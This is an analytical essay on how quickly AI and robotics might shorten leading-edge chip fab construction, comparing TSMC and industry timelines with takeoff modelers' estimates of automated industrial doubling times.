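# How far AI could speed up chip manufacturing: chip engineers and AI takeoff modelers compared

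## How a leading-edge fab is built, and what "faster" could mean

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that each hold many copies of a chip. Leading-edge fabs run the most advanced processes in volume production, and they make the processors used to train and run AI systems. Only a handful of firms can operate one. The largest is TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which manufactures chips that other firms, such as Nvidia, design. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, reports from 2021 figures that Taiwan has 92 percent of leading-edge production of logic chips, which process data rather than store it.

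Chip engineers and AI takeoff modelers disagree about how quickly the world could add such factories. Takeoff modelers estimate how fast AI capability and its physical effects could grow once AI does most of the work. They are interested in fabs because more chips allow more AI, and enough AI, with robots for the manual work, could build more fabs. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes the full version of this chip production feedback loop, in which robots do everything from mining the raw materials to operating the fab, and AI systems trained on the new chips design better robots.

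Forethought's researchers compare this chip production loop with two faster ones. AI can improve AI software, with a delay of about three months to train each new model. It can also improve chip technology, though existing factories then take many months to produce the new chips. The researchers say the chip production loop probably has the longest delay, because new fabs take years to build. They still estimate a chance of about 80 percent that this loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. The speed of progress would also affect who holds power. They expect an explosion in software alone to favour the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States, while one that depended on factories would be less sudden and more likely to involve countries with a strong industrial base, such as China.

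The practitioners, who build fabs, run them or study them for a living, tend to doubt that intelligence can remove the main delays, but they know different things. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, knows his customers' orders and the dates of his own projects, and he also has a commercial interest in telling investors that newcomers cannot catch up quickly. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, an engineering firm that according to Semiconductor Digest has helped build close to 300 fabs, knows how long a building takes. A process engineer may know exactly why one etching machine leaves more defects than its neighbour, but very little about the order books of the firms that make them. Industry analysts, such as Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, compare companies from outside and do not run production lines. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel names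 the Dutch toolmaker ASML as the top constraint on AI computing by 2030.

### What happens to a wafer

Engineers build a chip in layers. According to TechTarget, for each patterned layer a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects a circuit pattern onto it, and chemicals then etch away the background. The pattern comes from a plate called a mask, and a mask layer is one such pass with its own mask. A process step is any single operation, such as coating, exposing, etching, depositing a film, cleaning or measuring. An advanced chip has dozens of mask layers, each requiring many steps. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites the OECD as reporting that production can involve more than a thousand steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

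The finest patterns need an EUV tool, a lithography machine that prints with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML makes these machines. Older, more plentiful machines can print the coarser layers on the same chip.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Even rare errors reduce it sharply when there are many steps. If each of a thousand steps spoiled one chip in a thousand, only about 37% of the chips would work. A new fab therefore has to do a very large number of things almost perfectly before it has much to sell.

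Cycle time is the time one wafer takes to pass through every step. In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association put it at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, figures that *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) uses as a historical reference. Wafers spend part of that time being processed and part waiting for the next machine. A large fab can still finish thousands of wafers a day because it has wafers at every stage at once. The long cycle causes the most trouble when engineers change an early step and want to see the effect on the finished chip.

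### From empty site to full output

A project begins with land, power, water, a design and permits. *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, a Tom's Hardware article, cites Exyte's figures of about 19 months to build a fab in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. US projects take longer because permitting is slower and crews do not build around the clock. In a panel discussion that the materials supplier Entegris wrote up, Blaschitz gave about 20 months as the low end for building on an empty site, achievable today only in parts of Asia.

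Builders then construct the shell, including thick floor slabs that damp vibration and plants that make ultra-pure water. In Intel's fact sheet *How a Fab is Built* (2023), three of the fab's four levels exist to serve the fourth, the cleanroom, where the wafers are. In Semiconductor Digest, Blaschitz gives an example of a large modern fab that takes 30 to 40 million hours of work and $4–6 billion to build, excluding the machines.

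Crews then connect the building's main systems to the points where each tool will stand. The contractor JE Dunn stresses that this work must follow the planned tool layout, which determines the size and route of every pipe. Much of the piping arrives on racks assembled elsewhere. Cleanliness rules tighten at each stage, and inspectors must approve the connection points before any tool goes in.

Installing the machines is the next large job. Intel counts 1,200 tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment in a fab, while Exyte's larger example has 2,000 process tools with an average of 50 connections each. Some tools weigh more than 30 tonnes. Hamling writes in *Tooling up the CHIPS Act*, for the consultancy Deloitte, that the difficulty is buying, receiving, installing and qualifying hundreds of tools at the same time. Qualifying a tool means showing that it performs within its specification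 on wafer after wafer. Once a complete chain of tools works, engineers can run the first wafers through it and qualify the whole process in the same way, with customers testing the finished chips.

The ramp comes next, in which the fab raises yield and output to the planned level. Two web pages break the whole sequence down into months: SupplyICs' *2026 Semiconductor Fab Construction Timeline and Global Capacity Utilization Analysis*, which is unsigned, and iFactory's *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning*, from a software vendor. Neither is strong evidence, and the table is reliable only for rough proportions.

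| Stage | SupplyICs (months) | iFactory (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Shell and main utilities | 12–18 | 12–18 |
| Cleanroom commissioning (SupplyICs) or connecting systems (iFactory) | 9–12 | 6–12 |
| Tool installation and qualification | 12–15 | 6–12 |
| Yield ramp | 6–12 | no figure |

Wei gave a better figure for the whole process on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Asked about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a rival fab, he said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp, with "no shortcuts". That makes three to five years in total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same range, but as the time to build a fab.

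Wei gave a longer figure on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), where he said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new technology, build the capacity for it and ramp it up. He was speaking of A14, TSMC's next process generation, which is due to enter volume production in 2028. That figure includes research, most of which a company skips when it puts a proven process into a new building. The three to five years is therefore the better starting point for estimating how fast fabs could multiply.

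### Four measures of speed

So a fab can correctly be said to take 20 months, three years or seven years to build, because each figure counts up to a different event. Claims about AI making fabs "faster" are ambiguous in a similar way, since "faster" could refer to any of four quantities.

The time to a finished building is the shortest of these measures and the easiest to see, but volume production can start much later. In April 2026, Wei said that construction of TSMC's second Arizona fab was already complete and that volume production would begin in the second half of 2027. By the October call, which 张 (2026) transcribed in Chinese in *台积电法说会*, TSMC was moving in and installing tools and had brought the date forward slightly, to the third quarter of 2027. Even for the most experienced company in the business, that leaves at least 15 months between a finished building and the start of volume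 production.

The time to the first wafer falls somewhere in that gap. Making that wafer requires one working chain of tools, which may be a small part of what the fab will eventually hold, and no particular yield. A company can truthfully announce a first wafer long before it produces chips in any quantity.

Customers care about how long a fab takes to reach high volume at good yield, and lead time in the strict sense runs from the decision to build until that point. "Volume production" marks only the start of the increase in output. TSMC's 2-nanometer process (the name labels a generation of technology) entered high-volume manufacturing in the fourth quarter of 2025, with good yield according to Wei. It contributed no visible share of the company's wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026, 3 percent in the second and 8 percent in the third. Revenue trails production by some months because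 wafers spend so long in the fab, but this rate of increase is typical of a ramp.

Announcements can also make a fab seem faster to build than it is. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that TSMC said in October 2026 it would build another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, with production starting in the first half of 2028. That is under two years, which looks quicker than Wei's rule. But a company may begin planning and preparing a site well before it tells investors. TSMC has also run the 3-nanometer process since 2022, and the 2028 date is for the start of production, before the ramp.

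The last quantity, the doubling time of world capacity, describes the whole industry rather than a single project. A three-year lead time does not determine it, because companies can build many fabs at once. TSMC alone had nearly 20 under construction in October 2026, counting plants for advanced packaging, the step that joins logic and memory chips into a working AI processor.

The lead time determines how much capacity must be under construction to sustain a given growth rate. Suppose every fab takes three years to build and world capacity is to double every year. Capacity must then be eight times today's in three years, and every fab that will open by then must already be under way, so the capacity under construction must be seven times the capacity in operation. In general, if no old fabs close, the ratio of capacity under construction to capacity in operation is 2^(L/T) − 1, where L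 is the lead time and T is the doubling time. With the same three-year lead time, doubling every ten years needs a ratio of about 0.23. Cutting the lead time to one year would reduce the ratio needed for yearly doubling from 7 to 1.

It is arithmetically possible for fab capacity to double quickly even when each project is slow, but somebody has to supply tools, builders and engineers for seven new fabs for every one that exists, and keep doubling that supply each year. Shortening the lead time helps a great deal because it reduces the number of fabs under construction at once. The delay matters more when the new fabs are built using the output of earlier ones, as in the modelers' loop, where robots may have to wait for chips.

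Recent growth has been much slower than yearly doubling. TSMC has historically expanded its total capacity by a mid- to high single-digit percentage each year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the October call. At 5 to 9 percent a year, doubling takes 8 to 14 years. Output from single processes grows much faster. According to *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), which draws on Taiwanese press reports, TSMC's 3-nanometer output was 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and is expected to reach 210,000 by the middle of 2027. At that pace, it would double in about two years. Some of the increase comes from 5-nanometer tools that TSMC is converting, so total capacity grows by less than 3-nanometer output does.

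Existing fabs can also produce more wafers, and AI already helps somewhat. *Between Spark and Silicon* cites an industry analysis that associates AI with 3 to 5 percent higher equipment throughput in selected uses. A gain of that size on one group of machines may not raise the factory's total output if the wafers then wait at another group.

The supply of AI chips has grown faster than any of these figures for fabs. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) cites the research group Epoch's estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips has doubled every ten months. Supply can grow this fast because AI chips can take over production lines that used to serve phones and computers. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic production, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the growth of AI video. But they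 already used about 90 percent of the advanced packaging and of the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Wei said in July 2026 that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

Starting from a 12 percent share, three doublings of AI chip production would use nearly all of 2025's advanced logic production. At ten months per doubling, AI chip production could grow for two and a half years without a new logic fab. The time left is shorter now, since AI chips' move to 3-nanometer processes has likely raised their share. After that, the number of AI chips can grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity or gets more chips out of each wafer.

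## How fast modelers think an automated economy could copy itself

Takeoff modelers usually start with industry as a whole rather than with fabs. They ask how long its factories, machines and power plants would take to build a full copy of themselves if robots and AI did all the work. They call it an industrial explosion when automated factories build more automated factories and growth keeps accelerating.

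A country that doubled its factories today would have nobody to staff the new ones, so it consumes most of what it makes. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that about four-fifths of output is consumed and that most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also produce workers, far more output could go into new capital, meaning the buildings, machines and infrastructure that production needs. Capital would then compound like savings at a very high interest rate.

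Researchers have used three main methods to estimate how fast an automated economy could copy itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, compares the value of factories with their yearly output. Damon Binder, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses government statistics on what each industry buys from the others. Carl Shulman, who advised Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy, works from the price of a robot. Most of their estimates fall between a few months and a few years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they hadn't worked together. Binder helped suggest one of Forethought's methods, Davidson commented on Binder's drafts, and Shulman advised Davidson on an earlier report about takeoff.

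### Dividing a factory's value by its output

The simplest method divides the value of a factory by the value it adds in a year, which is its sales minus what it spends on materials and services. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year makes enough in one year to pay for another like it. If it adds half as much, it needs two years.

Forethought applies this to US manufacturing as a whole, using data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The figures in the text are $2.6bn of value added in 2022 and $5.4bn of physical capital. Both must be trillions. Binder's technical paper *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* draws on the same bureau's data and puts private plant and equipment across the US economy at about $27 trillion, and manufacturing cannot own only a five-thousandth of that. The slip cancels out in the ratio, which is 5.4 divided by 2.6, or about 2.1 years.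 (A summary table also prints the formula upside down, though the worked examples use it correctly.)

Davidson and Hadshar then lower their estimate to about a year or less because they think superhuman management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Without that adjustment, the estimate stays at about two years. They accept that complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they call this a small factor because determined builders have finished some very ambitious ones sooner. They also accept that the ratio leaves out the labour cost of making new capital, very roughly half the total, but they expect that running factories day and night would more than make up for it.

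The 2.1-year figure also omits two effects. New factories can start helping to build the next ones before the full second set exists, and this compounding would shorten the time to about 17 months. Wear lengthens it again, because some output has to replace old machines.

### Paying for a factory in a single year

Forethought's other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and got twice as much done per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. Such robots now cost about $100,000, so one would pay for itself in about five months.

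But that price covers only a small part of the factory that made the robot. Accountants spread a factory's cost over the years it is used, so if it lasts ten years, the price of each year's robots includes a tenth of the cost. An industry that doubles in one year needs a whole new factory for that year's robots, which raises the capital cost of each robot tenfold. Building quickly is also expensive. For these reasons, Forethought lengthens the estimate to one or two years. It then shortens the estimate to a year or less, assuming that about half of a robot's cost today pays for human cognitive work, which AI would do almost for free.

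In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (a different Patel from the chip analyst), Shulman had made the same correction and still concluded that the robot industry could double in months. His example was a robot that costs $50,000 and does a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year. He agreed that amortizing "factories and fabs" over one year instead of ten would raise capital costs about tenfold. But he expected savings at least as large from mass production, better designs and no longer having to pay for human expertise. The robot might then cost $5,000 to make on today's ten-year schedule, so the savings would roughly cancel the higher capital costs.

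A simple calculation, which comes from neither source, shows how much the doubling time depends on those savings. In the worst case, a robot's whole price c is a ten-year charge for factories and equipment. If the industry doubles every T years, that price rises to 10c/T. A robot that does work worth v a year earns vT in that time, which equals its price when T = √(10c/v). Forethought's prices give a doubling time of about two years. Shulman's $50,000 robot, doing $300,000 of work a year, gives about 15 months, and his $5,000 robot gives about five months.

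Under Shulman's assumptions, a doubling time of months is possible, but only with the tenfold savings. Those savings are plausible for robots, which use motors, batteries and metal parts that other industries already mass-produce. He suggested a similar saving for chips, but for a situation where chip technology has stopped improving and companies keep building the same kind of fab.

Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion is less clear. Their main text puts the first robot doubling time "on the order of a year", and a forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* has the physical infrastructure copying itself about once a year. Yet their appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades", which is odd after a list of reasons to expect the fast end of their range. That estimate does fit the historical precedent on the list, that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled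 about every two years when demand was strong. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar describe the whole piece as a rough research note, so "one to a few years" seems a fair reading.

### Von Neumann's maximum growth rate

All these calculations assume money can buy whatever the next factory needs, but it can't if the world makes too few machine tools. In work published in 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate growth from physical inputs, and Binder applies his method to modern data.

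Von Neumann's maximum growth rate is the fastest rate an economy can sustain if every industry follows a fixed recipe and nobody consumes anything, so all output goes back into production. Making a ton of steel, for example, uses up set amounts of ore, coal and electricity, and requires a mill, which slowly wears out. The economy grows fastest with one particular mix of industries, in which all of them expand at the same percentage rate and each makes exactly what the others need. If it makes more trucks than its other industries can use, the effort that went into the extra trucks is wasted.

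In symbols, let x list the output of each industry. For each unit of output, let A be the materials that the industries use up, D the equipment that wears out and B the equipment that has to be in place. Then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Output has to cover materials, replacements for worn equipment, and the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The maximum growth rate is the largest g for which some workable mix x satisfies the equation. With only one industry, g is the yearly output left after materials and wear, divided by the capital. This is the inverse of Forethought's ratio, except that it also accounts for wear. Binder's rates are continuous, so 0.69 a year means doubling every year.

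Binder's article uses 2017 US tables covering 402 industries to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in "well under two years" with construction delays. The technical paper, which keeps 398 of those industries, shows how the doubling time changes as the assumptions become more realistic. "Emergency running" below means the output that plants could reach in a national emergency, with machines working most of the time.

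| Assumptions in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI replace workers, plants run as today | 0.56 | 15 months |
| The same, with emergency running | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Emergency running, costlier mining and energy, construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

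Building the robots and computers that replace workers hardly slows this economy's growth. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body can do the work of about four people and that a server with eight AI chips can do the thinking of more than a hundred. The second assumption relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of ten thousand. But even if robots cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needed ten times the computing, the economy would double in a little over two years with plants running as they do today.

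This is the most careful of the three estimates because it requires the economy to make enough steel, machinery and electricity for its own growth. It assumes no inventions beyond those that automate labour, so AI research could make the real rate higher. But it also assumes the economy already has the ideal mix of industries, and today's economy is far from that. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition from today's mix to the ideal one. Output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, because it is now tiny compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity output takes about four years to double for the first time and about two more to double again, because it starts out large and each additional power plant requires a lot of capital. Binder treats electricity as the best single measure of how far the economy has grown, since every other industry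 needs it.

At the fast end, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers an economy with production redesigned for robots. The redesign removes offices and drivers' cabs, uses cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and brings back some older methods that needed more labour and less equipment. Binder's central estimate is that such an economy would double in four to eight months. This estimate is less secure than the one-year figure. For example, the upper estimates of how much designers could cut the cost of each type of equipment came from the AI model Claude, and Binder acknowledges having no empirical numbers to support them.

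### What a construction delay does to growth

A half-built factory ties up capital and produces nothing. *Part 3* explains the effect with a model of a single industry that reinvests everything. Suppose that its capital would grow at a rate g0 if new factories worked at once. With a delay of τ years, the factories that open today come from the output of τ years ago, when the industry was smaller by a factor of e^(gτ). The actual growth rate g therefore has to satisfy

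g · e^(gτ) = g0.

The following numbers are illustrative and are not Binder's. They start from g0 = 0.69 a year, which would mean doubling every year if there were no delay.

| Delay before new capital works | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 1.0 years |
| 6 months | 0.53 | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 0.44 | 1.6 years |
| 3 years | 0.29 | 2.4 years |
| 5 years | 0.22 | 3.1 years |

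Because projects overlap, the industry doubles in 2.4 years even if every factory takes three years to open.

The effective delay is also shorter than the construction time. Binder points out that builders commit capital gradually, so the average dollar is tied up for only about half the project. Wei's figures are two to three years to build a fab and one to two years to ramp up production. Halving both, the second because a fab already sells some chips during the ramp, gives an effective delay of 1.5 to 2.5 years. An economy made entirely of fabs, with the same g0, would then double in roughly two years. This estimate leaves out the shortages of tools, builders and engineers that such rapid growth could cause.

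To double every six months, an economy whose factories take three years to open would need capital that produces its own value about every four days. With a one-year delay, the figure would be about nine weeks. Once the delay is much longer than the doubling time, making factories more productive speeds growth very little, and nearly all further gains have to come from opening them sooner. The modelers' fastest scenarios therefore depend on lead times far more than their scenarios with doubling times of one or two years do.

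### From the average factory to a fab

Forethought's ratio would be misleading for TSMC because it depends on chip prices. A hypothetical chipmaker with $150 billion of plant and $100 billion of value added a year has a ratio of 18 months. If rivals appeared, prices fell and value added halved, the ratio would rise to three years, even though the fabs would contain the same machines and finish the same number of wafers. TSMC can charge high prices because other companies find leading-edge fabs so hard to copy, so the ratio makes fabs appear able to multiply faster when they are harder to copy.

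Company accounts distort the ratio further because they record old tools at their purchase price minus years of depreciation, which can be far less than a new set would cost. At best, the ratio gives how long TSMC would take to earn the money for a second set of fabs. Fabs make only chips, so other companies would still have to make the tools.

Binder's method addresses that last problem because it includes the industries that make the tools, but its data on fabs are coarse. The tables list what hundreds of industries buy, but the capital figures cover only about 70 groups of industries, so *Part 1* gives each industry its group's average. In effect, it assumes that a leading-edge fab has the capital needs of an average electronics plant. The data also describe American industry in 2017, while most leading-edge fabs and the only maker of EUV tools are outside the United States.

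The construction delays have a similar weakness. *Part 1* assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and other structures, and its example of good practice is Tesla's Shanghai car factory, built in 168 days. Exyte's figure for a fab in Taiwan is 19 months, not counting the production ramp. *Part 3* treats fabs more realistically. It gives chipmaking an extra delay for commissioning and a wafer cycle time of 90 days, then assumes that advanced AI could cut both to about a third. It also counts fab yield curves among the physical limits that AI cannot remove. But it leaves out the time buyers wait in a supplier's queue, on the grounds that this is not building time, which is reasonable if suppliers can expand along with everyone else.

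In the discussion below *Part 1*, a reader asked whether leading-edge chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder doubted it, because chipmaking accounts for a small part of the capital that the automated economy needs, and the economy can make up for long lead times by building more of that capital in advance. Suppose that fabs make up 2 percent of all capital, take three years to build and have to double in number every year. There would then be seven fabs under construction for every one in operation, so the economy would need 16 units of capital in fabs instead of 2, beside 98 units of everything else. It would need 14 percent more capital in total and grow a little more slowly. In a model like this, long build times only increase the capital an industry needs, and a small industry can need many times more without slowing the economy much.

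The argument works only if extra spending can produce the extra fabs; otherwise the share of capital is irrelevant. Suppose that every robot needs a processor from a leading-edge fab and that output of those processors can double only every three years. If the number of robots kept doubling every year, after three years there would be eight times as many robots but only twice as many processors, leaving three-quarters of the robots without one. Robot makers could take chips from other uses for a while, but after that robots would multiply no faster than processors. The same reader raised roughly this objection, asking whether huge spending would be enough to expand such a complex industry so much. Binder conceded that the model might miss a chip bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector, and that it could seriously slow growth if AI needed a thousand times more computing than assumed.

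Whether fabs can slow the rest of the economy's growth therefore depends on how replaceable their chips are. Another commenter suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, while production of older kinds of chip would be much easier to expand. More efficient AI would also help, since each robot would need less computing. But older chips and more efficient AI would help less with the loop in which more chips allow more AI, because the goal there is to make more leading-edge chips.

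None of the three estimates gives a figure in months for building a leading-edge fab. *The Industrial Explosion* discusses factories in general and warns that growth could slow if one type of capital doesn't get cheaper as fast as the rest. Forethought's earlier work on intelligence explosions says only that the years-long lag for new fabs might shorten. One of its scenarios starts at about the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress because of such delays, and reaches doubling times of months or less much later. Binder's article mentions fabs once, as an example of the equipment that the statistics record.

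Shulman comes closest to estimating how fast fabs could multiply. His doubling time of months applies to robots and the industry that makes them, but he began by asking how soon computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment could together produce an equivalent set. If the new robots need new leading-edge chips, fabs would have to multiply at nearly the same speed. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Rob Wiblin asked him about the years it takes to build a fab. Shulman gave reasons to expect faster expansion, including that TSMC and ASML limit their expansion for fear of weak demand, but he gave no construction time. He pointed out that some makers of complex products have grown by 30 or 50 percent a year for many years, which means doubling every 1.7 to 2.6 years. That is far faster than TSMC's total capacity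 has grown but much slower than doubling in months.

Growth estimates from people with fab experience can be much lower. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a writer who has spent more than three years building and deploying AI in fabs guesses that human-level AI would raise the growth of advanced-chip production from 14 percent a year to about 17 or 18 percent. At that rate, production would take more than four years to double.

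## Why modelers expect capable AI to shorten fab projects

Modelers expect much more than 17 or 18 percent growth a year because they think capable AI would provide things that money cannot buy quickly today, above all skilled labour. AI would have to shorten the three to five years that, by Wei's rule, a fab takes to build and ramp up. Money alone does not explain the modelers' expectation. TSMC has spent about $150 billion on plant and equipment over five years, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that Nvidia's earnings for 2025 alone could pay for the last three of those years.

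### Human hands under AI direction

Shulman starts from the idea that factories pay people mainly for knowing what to do. He told the podcaster Patel that even in an advanced factory, workers spend most of their time looking and deciding, and only a limited part moving their hands. An AI could take over the decisions by watching and listening through a smartphone on a worker's headset and talking an untrained person through each movement. Modelers expect this to come first because it doesn't need robots.

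Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become about twice as productive, as AI brought average ones up to the level of the best. Better planning would make organisations about three times as productive. The number of manual workers would also double, as people moved out of office jobs that AI had taken over. These three factors multiply to twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten.

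They base the first two factors on existing differences between workers and between firms. In two studies of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the average produced 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. Firms two standard deviations above the average were 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. But the footnotes to Forethought's forum version also cite a study in which workers three standard deviations above average were 25 times as productive as the median. A commenter on the forum argued that if a few workers are that much better, the tenfold figure could be far too low.

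Chipmaking seems to be short of skilled people. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), find that because of this shortage, manufacturing growth alone probably won't bring the world's cumulative AI computing past 10^36 operations by 2034, although they think a significant expansion is plausible. Having AI direct workers would probably help most while crews install and qualify tools, since Forethought's proposal includes an AI that tracks everyone's work and adjusts the plan as it goes. It could also help during the ramp at a new site, where many technicians are inexperienced. The AI would have to follow live video and know each machine about as well as the best technician does.

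A tenfold rise in output would not open a fab ten times sooner, though. Doubling the number of manual workers lets the industry build more fabs at once but shortens each project much less. The threefold gain comes from making ordinary firms as good as the top ones, which leaves less room for improvement at TSMC, already the top firm. Exyte's construction times suggest that a US project that ran as smoothly as a Taiwanese one would take roughly half as long, while a Taiwanese project would have less to gain. Davidson and Hadshar also expect AI to improve the quality of a firm's physical equipment more slowly until advanced robots are available, and a fab depends on its equipment more than most factories do.

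### Converting existing industry

Shulman expects AI to direct car factories to switch to making robots, much as American car factories switched to making military vehicles during the Second World War. The car industry makes more than 60 million vehicles a year, and he calculates that the same weight of machinery would make a billion human-sized robots. People directed by AI would build the first robots, which would then take over the manual work, including building fabs.

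*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch, gives a much lower starting point.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
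| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

They do not trust the trend in humanoid robots, because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They looked at wartime production to estimate how a sudden surge in demand could affect growth. American fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the wartime surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. Soviet tank production sped up from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

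Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. New robot factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting a car plant in those Western countries would be quicker, taking six to ten months. By the end of 2030, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year; 5 to 10 million is plausible, but more than 15 million would need unusual luck.

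Shulman's billion is at least a hundred times the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible. He was describing what a fully converted car industry could make, with no date attached, but his calculation, based on weight, also doesn't account for the supply of parts. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. If all the planetary reducers made today went into humanoids, they would supply about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could rise 10- to 30-fold under a demand shock, partly because reducers "are not semiconductors". Their makers work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and need no cleanrooms. These differences are a reason to expect chip production to expand more slowly.

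These estimates also leave out most of what the modelers expect. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. They do not model superintelligent AI directing the effort, and they mostly set aside robots that help build more robots. A modeler can therefore accept their numbers as a baseline and still expect faster growth.

Converting existing factories would help less with fabs themselves. A car plant already has much of what it needs to assemble tanks or robots, but no other industry owns spare EUV tools. Chipmakers can convert only the lines they already have, as TSMC is doing, and those will run out.

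Much of the wartime growth behind Epoch's factors came from plants that already existed, so applying those factors to TSMC's usual capacity growth of 5 to 9 percent a year would give a misleading doubling time of about 10 to 22 months. Synthetic rubber is a better guide because the United States had almost no such industry before the war. Building one took four years, even with wartime urgency and massive government funding.

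### Robots on the building site

Forethought counts on robots working around the clock, which would add little at an operating fab because fabs already run day and night. Construction could gain more, especially in the United States, where crews usually stop overnight.

If robots could do construction work, labour would be plentiful. Blaschitz's example of a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work to build. Working at human speed for 8,000 hours a year, 7,500 to 10,000 robots could supply those hours in six months. At Epoch's low figure for 2030, one year's output of humanoids could staff about 150 such sites. The order of tasks would then matter more than the number of workers, since a cleanroom must be built before lithography machines can be installed in it.

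Forethought recognises that builders can shorten a project only so far. Doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks instead of one to two years, which Davidson and Hadshar call a 50-fold speed-up. They expect this to be very expensive and probably to need significant technological progress. Their figures for better workers and better-run firms multiply to a six-fold cut in doubling times, but they thought that was too aggressive given how hard it is to build factories quickly, so they assume AI management would cut doubling times by a factor of two to four.

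This part of the argument depends on robots that can weld pipes, move delicate machines and work in a cleanroom without contaminating it. Binder expects general AI to be able to control these robots, because an AI that could do every remote job would already have mastered spatial reasoning and real-time control. He points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work if they are controlled competently. Production could still grow if there were a few tasks that robots could not do. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could do the remaining one.

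Binder's last argument works for a whole economy but is weaker for a single fab. A former truck driver cannot immediately repair a lithography machine, so freed workers would need long training or very good AI direction. People also disagree about when such robots will arrive. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself without people within 10 years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is 50 years.

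### Mass-producing what suppliers now make by the handful

An EUV tool contains thousands of parts, and Shulman described many of ASML's suppliers as "incredibly exotic". Some make a component that has no other use, in such small numbers that no standard equipment exists to make it. If the world made 10 or 100 times as many chips on the same process, those suppliers could switch to mass production and their costs would fall.

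In Forethought's data on other hardware industries, costs have halved with every 1 to 2.5 doublings of production. At that rate, making ten times as many of a part, or about 3.3 doublings, would cut its cost to between 10 and 40 percent of today's. Shulman's tenfold saving for chips is at the optimistic end of that range. After that, he expected the electricity to run the chips to become the main limit.

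This could shorten the wait for tools, but Shulman was talking about cost. A part can become cheap and still take a year to arrive if its maker has a long queue. Mass production would probably shorten queues too, since a standard production line is easier to copy than a workshop that depends on a few specialists. But the supplier would have to build that line first, and it would need to be confident that orders would last.

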